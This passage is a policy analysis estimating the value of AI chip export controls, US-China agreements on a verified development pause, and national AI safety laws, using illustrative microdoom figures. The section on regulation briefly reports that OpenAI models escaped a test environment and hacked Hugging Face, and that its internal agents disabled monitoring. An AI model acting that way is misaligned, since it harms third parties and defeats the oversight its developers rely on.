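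Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. The November rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this amount equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Exporters also need licences for five countries where the government sees a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore. It is unclear whether the rule would survive a legal challenge, because the bureau that issued it had earlier advised that the export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, and had asked Congress to change this by law.

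Smuggling is the best-measured weakness in the controls. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI estimates the total number of diverted chips in two ways. The first starts from indictments and news investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or were diverted. Two cases account for about 90% of these. The analysts then scale the figure up because they think only about a quarter of diverted chips are detected. That share is a guess based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The second method multiplies the number of dealers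 in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000, which are closer than one would expect from such rough inputs.

In the largest case, US prosecutors in March charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an alleged scheme in which a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion of servers, at least $510 million of which went on to China. In October the US Department of Justice announced another arrest, over more than $300 million of servers. Courts have not yet tested these allegations, but customs records separately support them. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to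 China.

At 40% of their peak speed, 660,000 H100s could complete more than 20 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each in 100 days. In practice, the smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, who also use them to serve customers. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong have almost as much raw computing power as all the chips smuggled through 2025, so one decision about licences or imports can matter as much as years of policing smuggling.

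### The effect on Chinese developers

The effect of the export controls depends on how much compute China would have had without them. IFP, a think tank that favours the controls, modelled this for 2026. With no American exports and no smuggling, the US would obtain 31 times as much AI compute as China. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a more advanced chip than the H200, the US would obtain less than four times as much. Assuming no smuggling is unrealistic, so the true effect of the controls is smaller than these figures suggest.

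A rough calculation converts such ratios into time. Heim and colleagues found that the compute used to train notable models doubles about every six months, or about fourfold a year. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, the leaders' effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A country with one thirty-first of the leader's compute would then trail by log 31 ÷ log 12 = 1.4 years, and one with a quarter would trail by about 0.6 years. Strict controls would therefore add about ten months of delay, assuming both countries know the same algorithms and put the same share of their chips into their largest training run.

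The observed gap is similar. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. In April, CAISI (2026), a US government centre that evaluates AI models, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Stanford's AI Index found that the two countries' best models differed by only 2.7% in performance (reported in Caixin Global, 2026), though a small difference in score can still take months to close.

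None of these measurements isolates the effect of export controls. Chinese companies might have caught up without the controls, or might have trailed anyway because they had less money to spend. The gap has not clearly widened as the rules have tightened. This may be because of smuggled and rented chips, or because of efficient methods, which developers short of chips have good reason to look for.

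### Why a wider gap may not lower the risk

Even a ten-month delay for Chinese developers would not in itself reduce existential risk. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and if the leading developer causes the catastrophe, slowing its rivals saves nobody directly. The delay helps if the leader uses the time to make its systems safer, if the rival would have been more reckless, or if having fewer developers near the frontier makes an agreement easier. These are all plausible, but counting chips can't establish any of them. A threshold that puts safety duties on American developers addresses the danger from the leader more directly than an export control does.

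Controls could also raise the risk. A government that thinks a rival is holding it back has reason to hurry, keep its AI work secret and distrust any proposal for joint limits. After the November rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and an economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* described a "spiral of additional export controls". Yet Presidents Trump and Xi held a cordial summit that same week, and the Chinese account of it included a promise of more cooperation on AI. So tighter controls don't rule out cooperation, though one friendly meeting is little evidence of how either government will behave when it thinks it is losing a race.

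A related worry is that controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry, after which the US could no longer withhold anything. Chinese companies have worked harder on their own chips since 2022, and American officials seem to have allowed H200 sales partly to slow this, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Defenders of the controls reply that Chinese production is still far too small. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia this year, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. An article defending the controls, published by the American foreign-policy institute CFR, estimates that Huawei would have less than half of Nvidia's output in 2027 even if it increased production a hundredfold.

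China has restricted imports of H200 chips even though the US allows the sales, so selling it more chips would probably not end its drive for self-sufficiency. This strengthens the reply, which is convincing for the next few years but much weaker for a policy that has to work for decades.

Heim and colleagues raise a different danger, that central control of compute could entrench authoritarian regimes. A regime that used it to stay in power forever would also be an existential catastrophe, and would count against compute governance in the same units as extinction.

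### How the effect decays

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed compute limit becomes less restrictive each year. Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today. After three years, it would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ if the requirement falls threefold a year, or 4.6 × 10²³ if it falls sixfold a year.

The November rule illustrates this. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The table shows how long they would take to train a model with that capability.

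| Years from now | Falling threefold a year | Falling sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.6 years | 10.6 years |
| 1 | 3.5 years | 1.8 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 3.5 months |
| 3 | 4.7 months | 18 days |

Such a cluster is useless for this purpose today, but in three years it could be enough, and the licence rule would still let a Chinese company rent it.

The speed of this decay is uncertain. *Compute & Hardware*, from the EA Crux Project wiki, attributes to Epoch AI an estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate the compute requirement falls 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, so the sixfold case lies just above the range. Over three years, a requirement of 10²⁶ operations would fall to 1.7 × 10²⁵ at the slow end of the range and 6.8 × 10²³ at the fast end, a 25-fold difference. These rates describe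 past language models, and future progress could be faster if AI systems help with research.

How much the decay matters depends on where the danger comes from. Heim and colleagues point out that efficiency gains also help the leaders. As long as more compute keeps producing better models, the few companies with the most chips will build the most capable ones, and governments can still find those companies. Controls therefore last longer against a risk that only the most advanced system poses than against a fixed capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, that smaller developers will eventually be able to afford. Some specialised models already need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed.

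A threshold of 10²⁶ operations became a common standard after a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, and the EU AI Act also uses a compute threshold. If the figure never changes and the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they will reach 64 times that figure within three years, and many more developers will fall under the rules. Belfield wants thresholds to rise so that they cover only a few frontier systems. But raising a threshold also exempts models that would have been dangerous enough to regulate when legislators first set it. Heim and colleagues recommend regular reviews, which would help only if reviewers also looked at what models below the threshold can do.

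### An illustrative figure for compute governance

Analysts of export controls mostly measure effects in chips, dollars and months. There seems to be no well-known published estimate for compute governance in basis points, microdooms or life-years, although one may exist. The inputs below are again illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose a $50 million programme of research and advocacy raises the chance of effective compute controls by 0.2 percentage points, and such controls would lower existential risk from 10% to 8%. The expected reduction is 0.002 × 0.02, or 40 microdooms. That is 0.8 microdooms per $1 million, compared with 2 in the illustration for alignment research. Counting only people alive today, the programme would secure about 0.26 life-years per dollar.

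The median estimate is 0.8 microdooms per $1 million, with a reasonable 90% interval of 0.027 to 24. The estimate of the programme's effect on the chance of controls could easily be 20 times too high or too low, a range of 0.01 to 4 percentage points. The estimated reduction in risk could be off by a factor of five either way, a range of 0.4 to 10 points. If the two errors are lognormal and independent, they combine to a factor of about 30 either way, and the mean is 6.8 microdooms per $1 million, far above the median.

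The figure of 0.8 holds only if the controls do no harm and still work when dangerous systems arrive. If there is an even chance that better algorithms will have made them useless by then, the result falls to 0.4. If there is also a one in four chance that the controls raise the risk by as much as they would otherwise lower it, the result halves again, to 0.2.

The estimate should also include costs to other people. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in one quarter, or roughly $10 billion a year. If effective controls cost American companies that much in sales for five years, raising the probability of such controls by 0.2 percentage points adds an expected $100 million to the programme's $50 million. Including this cost lowers the estimate from 0.8 to 0.27 microdooms per $1 million. This probably overstates the loss, since Nvidia could sell many of the same chips to other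 customers.

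## International coordination

If one company or government slows AI development alone, its rivals may overtake it and leave the world no safer. International coordination is meant to solve this problem, but it can take very different forms. States can issue a declaration of a shared principle, which each government decides how to apply. They can set up an incident channel to warn each other when something goes wrong. They can also make a verified agreement to limit or slow AI development, in which each side can check whether the other complies.

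Declarations and channels for communicating about incidents don't restrict what developers train. Only a verified agreement would directly change the way developers build dangerous systems, so how much a diplomatic campaign reduces existential risk depends mostly on how much it raises the chance of such an agreement.

### Where the US and China stand

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. In almost identical texts, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected them to share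 methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after the US had tightened its chip controls. They announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI. But Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the US opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The presidents expect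 to meet again in Miami in December.

The talks have therefore produced a declaration and an incident channel, which could still lower the risk a little. If one government lost control of an AI system, it could warn the other, and a quick explanation might keep the other side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Such contacts may also build the trust a treaty needs, but this can take a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree to let each other's inspectors onto missile sites until 1987. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites those inspections as evidence that rivals can check each other. It also reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, considers the higher forms of global agreement unlikely.

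### What a verified pause could be worth

The best-known proposal for a verified agreement is Plan A, which forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in July. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it as a wish list rather than a prediction. In the plan, the US and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters.

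*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models shorter pauses between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The model starts when AI can automate software engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months, and the leader's AI alone carries a 75% risk of catastrophe.

The 75% is a judgment that Gan took from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, and Gan treats the results as a scenario, not an estimate. Many people would start much lower, at Samotsvety's 25% or at the medians of 5% to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. The scenario still shows how the benefit depends on who pauses and for how long.

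When both countries race, the total risk is 80%. If only the leader pauses, it can stop for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. If it puts the freed compute into safety research, the risk falls to 29%. If both countries pause, they can stop for longer. The table converts each improvement into microdooms and shows the expected benefit of a programme that makes the improvement 0.1 percentage points more likely.

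| Change | Risk before and after | Microdooms averted if it happens | Expected microdooms from a 0.1-point higher chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race to 12-month pause by the leader | 80% to 29% | 510,000 | 510 |
| Pause by the leader to 12-month pause by both | 29% to 27% | 20,000 | 20 |
| 12-month to 24-month pause by both | 27% to 6.7% | 203,000 | 203 |
| 24-month to 36-month pause by both | 6.7% to 2.3% | 44,000 | 44 |
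| 36-month to 48-month pause by both | 2.3% to 1.5% | 8,000 | 8 |

A one-year agreement is worth 53 percentage points if both countries would otherwise have raced, but only two if the leader would have paused anyway. A campaigner who claims all 53 points therefore has to show that the leader would not have paused alone. If the leader would have paused anyway, an agreement helps mainly by making a longer pause possible.

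Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now wants the US to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He thinks Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. In Gan's model, the follower likewise depends on the leader, initially getting 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. But that share comes from fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's guesses about the two countries' positions, so it doesn't independently support Kokotajlo's view.

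The results also depend on whether the first country to reach the final level ends the danger from both. Gan's main version assumes that it does, for instance by using its AI for defence. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until that country also reaches the final level, the risk is 79% with a 24-month pause by both countries, compared with 99% in a race.

### What delay buys and what it costs

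In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out when waiting lowers the risk. Gan separates the danger of keeping a powerful model in use, which grows every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which grows with every step in capability. A pause stops the second danger but not the first. Safety research done during the pause lowers both dangers afterwards.

Gan measures danger by the cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over time. A cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so the 75% risk corresponds to an H of 1.386. At the start of the period, a month's pause adds about 0.002 to H. A month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard, or about 0.115, so the pause removes about 50 times as much hazard as it adds. A year's pause reduces the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493 and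 adds 0.018, for a total risk of 40%.

Gan set the productivity of safety research at a value that would produce this result, so the result can't confirm that a year's pause would work so well. The 40% is the AI Futures Project's judgment of the risk under a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

The timing of a pause also matters, because three quarters of the hazard in a full-speed race falls in the last three months. By then, just operating the most advanced models would carry a more than 40% chance of catastrophe in a single month, so a pause that began then would itself be very dangerous. Under Plan A, the pause also comes at about that level of capability, but only after years of slower development in which safety research could catch up.

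How the developers use the pause matters even more. In Gan's two-country scenario, if the leader pauses alone for 12 months, the risk falls from 80% to 71% when it uses the freed compute to serve customers, and to 29% when it uses that compute for safety research. An agreement that only stops training could therefore miss most of the benefit.

Customers lose some value when development is delayed. In one of Gan's policies, a developer spends a year on safety research alone, then resumes development and gives all its spare compute to safety. This leaves a risk of 8%. Customers get nothing for 30 months, but they lose only 13% of the value of five years of services, because most of that value comes later, when models are better and compute is more plentiful. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes in the central case, a version with 7.5 months of initial research reduces this loss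 to 4.1%.

People who die during a pause may lose far more. At Bostrom's rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.76% of the world's population dies each year. If a successful superintelligence would let people live for many centuries, each of those deaths costs about as much as a death in the catastrophe. If only people alive today count, and the agreement lowers the risk from 10% to 5%, it does more good than harm as long as the delay is shorter than about seven years:

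**ln(0.95 ÷ 0.90) ÷ 0.0076 = 7.1 years.**

If the agreement lowers the risk by only one percentage point, the longest acceptable delay is about 18 months. Someone who also counts future generations can accept a longer delay, because the people who die during it are then a much smaller part of what is at stake.

Other catastrophes can happen during a pause. As an illustration, if nuclear war, engineered pandemics and similar dangers carried an existential risk of 0.1 percentage points a year, and a successful AI would remove that risk, a five-year pause would add half a percentage point of risk. This would cancel a tenth of a five-point benefit from the pause.

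The loudest objection to Plan A, according to thezvi in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, is that superintelligence isn't close, so nobody should make large sacrifices to slow down. IFP adds that a slowdown could mean giving up faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. If superintelligence is far off, a pause today would sacrifice these benefits right away, and safety research during the pause would study models that may differ greatly from the dangerous ones.

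This argues strongly against pausing now, but less strongly against preparing to pause. IFP itself proposes conditional limits. Experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too risky, and companies would have reason to move resources elsewhere only once they crossed those thresholds. These limits would avoid most of the drawbacks of a pause if progress is slow, but they have to take effect early, because inspections take time to negotiate and the danger may rise very quickly near the end.

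### How long an agreement could hold

An agreement also has to last. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) examines whether states could verify limits on AI and, if so, whether they would accept the monitoring this requires. Gan combines these questions in a game between the two countries. The game uses made-up numbers, but it shows how one problem leads to the other.

Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other doesn't respond in time. If the other country catches it in time, they are back in a race and it gets 1.0. Let p be the chance of being caught in time. Cheating doesn't pay if

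**p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,**

which means that p must be at least 32%. Inspectors therefore don't need to be nearly certain of catching a cheat. However, this is only enough to make cheating unattractive. A government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

The amount of monitoring needed to reach 32% depends on how long the leader has to respond before the follower catches up. This time shrinks during the pause even if everyone complies, because both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later has more compute and needs less time. Neither country will accept monitoring if its burden exceeds the 1.5 that the country gains from avoiding a race.

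| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

In the example, cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts at least 31.8 months, and if monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation never starts. Committing both countries to the same safety research extends cooperation to 25.5 months by making it safer and more valuable. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, cooperation ends after 10.9 months. Plan A's pause lasts five years, so it would need much cheaper monitoring, limits on new chips, or governments that value cooperation far more than those in the example.

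The only downside of monitoring in this game is the resources it uses. Inspections can also reveal military secrets, and Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that this is why arms control is so rare. Including that risk in the game would make the agreement harder to sustain.

Governments also have to keep believing that the danger is great. When Gan replaces the game's made-up risks with those of the takeoff scenario and lowers the full-speed risk from 75% to 25%, the two countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails within days at the original monitoring cost. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* similarly warns that a pause depends on both countries staying convinced that rapid AI progress is unacceptably dangerous, but presidents change and public support may fade.

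A failed agreement might even do harm. *plan a by ai 2040* warns that a race after a breakdown would be much faster and more dangerous than one without the plan, because chips would have accumulated in the meantime. In Gan's model, compute grows sixteenfold during a two-year pause, and research then runs about four times as fast at the same level of capability. But the risk still falls sharply in the model, even though every pause ends with both countries returning to full speed, because they have spent the time on safety research. The warning is right if that research achieves little, or if the deal breaks down before much of it is done.

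### An illustrative figure for international coordination

The inputs are again illustrative, not estimates. Suppose a $100 million programme of research and diplomacy raises the chance of a verified agreement by 0.1 percentage points, and the agreement would lower existential risk from 10% to 5%. The expected reduction in risk is 0.001 × 0.05, or 50 microdooms. That is 0.5 microdooms per $1 million, compared with 2 for alignment research and 0.8 for compute governance. If only people alive today count, the programme secures about 0.16 life-years per dollar.

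Five percentage points is a cautious figure compared with Gan's results for a two-year pause. The pause removes about 95% of the cumulative hazard if the first country to finish ends the danger, and about two thirds if it doesn't. If the risk is 10%, these reductions are about 9.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Both assume full compliance for two years, which a real agreement might not achieve.

A reasonable 90% interval runs from 0.005 to 50 microdooms per $1 million, a factor of 100 either way. This is much wider than the factor of 10 for alignment research or 30 for compute governance. Most of the width comes from the programme's effect on the chance of an agreement. If the reduction in risk could be five times too high or too low, the change in the chance must be uncertain by a factor of about 75 to give the full interval:

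**√((ln 75)² + (ln 5)²) ≈ ln 100.**

The change in the chance could then be anywhere from about 0.001 to 7.5 percentage points, and it accounts for nearly 90% of the variance on a logarithmic scale. Knowing it exactly would shrink the interval to between 0.1 and 2.5 microdooms. Knowing the reduction in risk exactly would hardly help, since the interval would still run from about 0.007 to 37. (The reduction itself could be between 1 and 25 points, and the upper end is possible only if the risk from AI is well above 10%.)

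The interval is wide because nobody can check such a small probability against experience. The programme will almost certainly make no difference, but if it succeeds, it averts 50,000 microdooms. A funder who sees it fail learns almost nothing about whether its chance of success was one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. Alignment research at least produces intermediate results that a funder can inspect. An agreement also needs the consent of two governments, and an outside campaign may have little influence on either. If the estimate is lognormally distributed, this uncertainty implies a mean of about 25 microdooms per $1 million, fifty times the median.

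The median of 0.5 assumes that the agreement holds. Suppose instead that it has a 60% chance of holding, a 20% chance of lapsing harmlessly, and a 20% chance of breaking down in a way that raises the risk by 5 points. The expected reduction is then 2 points, and the result falls to 0.2 microdooms per $1 million.

Delay lowers the figure too. Suppose the agreement holds but delays by two years a superintelligence that would greatly lengthen lives. For someone who counts only people alive today, the deaths in the meantime cancel about 1.4 of the 5 points, which leaves the equivalent of 0.36 microdooms. The cost to society could matter more. If a pause cost the world $1 trillion in lost services and growth, raising the chance of a pause by 0.1 percentage points would add an expected $1 billion to the programme's $100 million. Each $1 million of total cost would then avert about 0.045 microdooms,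 less than a tenth of the figure based on the funder's spending alone.

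## National regulation and voluntary commitments

A national law needs the consent of only one government, and a company can make a safety promise without any government's consent. Legislators often turn existing promises into legal duties, as California did in September 2025 with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. In the act's findings, which *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces, legislators acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. These documents describe how a company tests its models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. Legislators made the frameworks compulsory because they thought some developers were reporting too little.

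Like a campaign for compute controls, a campaign for a law succeeds only if the law is adopted, is enforced and changes what developers do. A campaign for a voluntary pledge avoids the legislature, but nobody can fine a company simply for breaking a pledge. In both cases, developers also pay for extra testing, security and paperwork.

### What bound developers by late 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). An amendment this July postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment software but left these duties in place. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market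 access* (2026), it can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It included additional questions for providers of models that pose a "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the most capable ones. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, interprets the requests as the end of a very cooperative period. But the office still has to know what to ask about. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post (reported by Gao Ya in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 2026).

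SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year must also publish a framework and follow it, even for models that only their own staff use. The law does not specify what standards the framework must contain (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

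New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same subjects, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News.

The EU's maximum fine for a large developer is far higher than California's. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $1.2 billion. Suppose this developer could save $50 million by skipping a required safety test. The EU fine would make skipping it unprofitable if the chance of paying the maximum were above about 4%. In California, even if the developer were certain to pay the maximum fine for one violation, it would still be $49 million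 better off.

SB 53 therefore has to work mostly through publicity and through other laws that give published statements legal weight. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under public nuisance law and a ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Losing those profits could cost OpenAI far more than a fine under SB 53.

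Bonta also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. If the court agrees, breaking a voluntary promise could become expensive. Companies might then keep their promises or promise less. They might also disclose less, since Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that its internal agents had disabled monitoring. OpenAI replies that every major AI company faces the same problem and that it has investigated the attack openly.

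### Evidence that the laws changed conduct

There is very little evidence so far. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. It covers the first months of the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act. The index's researchers believe the Code came too late to affect how much companies disclosed, but found that it affected what the disclosures contained. One of the index's leaders helped write the Code. No company in the index from outside Europe and the United States had signed it.

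*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined model descriptions on Hugging Face about a month after the Act's transparency duties began. It found 1,394 that mentioned the Act, but 1,128 of them did so only in short statements, mostly about who was responsible for compliance rather than how anyone complied. Most publishers there are not frontier developers, and some may comply without naming the law. Still, the study shows that publishers can easily respond to a legal duty with only a short statement.

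The clearest change since SB 53 passed is in OpenAI's position on AI regulation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had opposed the law but asked for a tougher one in August. The hack seems a much likelier cause than anything in the law, which did not cover it (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the law's author, called that omission a mistake.

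A law can also be valuable for the information it produces. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, presents SB 53 as a response to the risk that legislators will entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or act too late if they wait. Under SB 53, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, which should help legislators write better rules later.

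The years-per-dollar formula can include the value of the information a law produces. Suppose a weak law directly lowers existential risk by 0.005 percentage points, or 50 microdooms. If its incident reports also raise the chance of a stronger law by one percentage point, and the stronger law would lower risk by one percentage point, the information is worth another 100 microdooms. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a law that changes little at first may still be worth having. The benefit disappears if officials never read the reports or if dangerous systems arrive before the stronger law.

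### How a government prices a catastrophe

Governments routinely put a price on the risk of death when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the standard American method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates to put the risk at about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade.

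They then consider a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume these measures would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation has four steps.

1. With a world population of just under 9 billion, a catastrophe kills at least five ninths of all people. A 0.1-point cut in its probability therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
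2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for a statistical life is $7 million, derived from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. At this value, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays at the start and the benefit arrives ten years later, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

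The benefits exceed the costs by about 60%, though some of the inputs to this estimate are deliberately pessimistic. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a central value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. About 80% of the American life-years saved belong to people already alive, so future generations hardly affect the result. In the first estimate, the benefits to people already alive are worth $517 billion, which is still more than the measures cost.

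Shulman and Thornley want a policy that voters would accept. A government that gave great weight to people not yet born might have to raise taxes and cut pensions for tiny reductions in risk. They think such a government would lose voters' support, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve almost as much.

The weak point is the estimate that the measures would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley say they lack the space to defend it fully. Instead, they ask readers to imagine many worlds consistent with what we now know, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the number easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. On their most cautious inputs, the measures fail the cost-benefit test if they lower the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points. With the central value of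 life and the lower discount rate, the measures need to lower it by only 0.025 points to pass.

The case for spending on pandemic prevention can rest on experience. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Lowering the annual chance of one by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, without any assumption about unprecedented disasters. There is no comparable record of AI disasters, and AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the spending in their plan. The result for the whole package is therefore weak evidence about AI measures alone, and even weaker evidence about a law that regulates companies instead of funding research.

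If an existential catastrophe would kill everyone, averting a microdoom would save an expected 330 American lives, worth about $1.2 billion on the same cautious assumptions. In the illustrations so far, averting one costs a funder between $500,000 and $2 million. All of these programmes would pass the test easily, so a government can use it to show that they are worth funding, but not to decide which to fund first.

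Lowering existential risk can justify heavy compliance costs. A law that lowered the risk by one percentage point would be worth about $12 trillion to Americans. If it lowered the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, it would be worth about $120 billion, and it could cost more than that if it delayed many useful products.

### An illustrative figure for regulation

The inputs here are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose a $100 million campaign raises the chance of an enforced national law by 0.5 percentage points, and the law would lower existential risk from 10% to 9%. The expected reduction is 0.005 × 0.01, or 50 microdooms, which is 0.5 microdooms per $1 million. This equals the figure for international coordination because the national law would lower risk only a fifth as much as the international agreement, but the same money raises its chance of happening five times as much. Counting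 only people alive today, the campaign would secure about 0.16 life-years per dollar.

A reasonable 90% interval is 0.017 to 15 microdooms per $1 million, a factor of 30 either way. As with compute governance, the estimate of the campaign's effect on the chance of a law could be off by a factor of 20 in either direction, and the estimate of the law's effect on risk by a factor of five. The law might therefore lower risk by 0.2 to 5 percentage points. If the errors are lognormal and independent, the mean is about 4.2 microdooms per $1 million.

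The errors are probably not independent, however, because the bills that pass tend to be those that change industry practice least. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills and finds that the most demanding ones failed, while modest ones that followed industry practice became law. California's governor vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 also lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

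An analyst who ignores this pattern can get a result that is much too high. Suppose a weak bill has a 50% chance of passing and would lower risk by 0.02 points, while a strong one has a 5% chance and would lower it by one point. The average chance is 27.5% and the average reduction is 0.51 points, so multiplying the averages gives an expected reduction of 0.14 points. Multiplying chance by reduction for each bill and then averaging gives the correct figure of 0.03 points, about a fifth as much. The one-point reduction in the main illustration needs a law considerably stronger than SB 53, which a campaign may be less likely to get passed.

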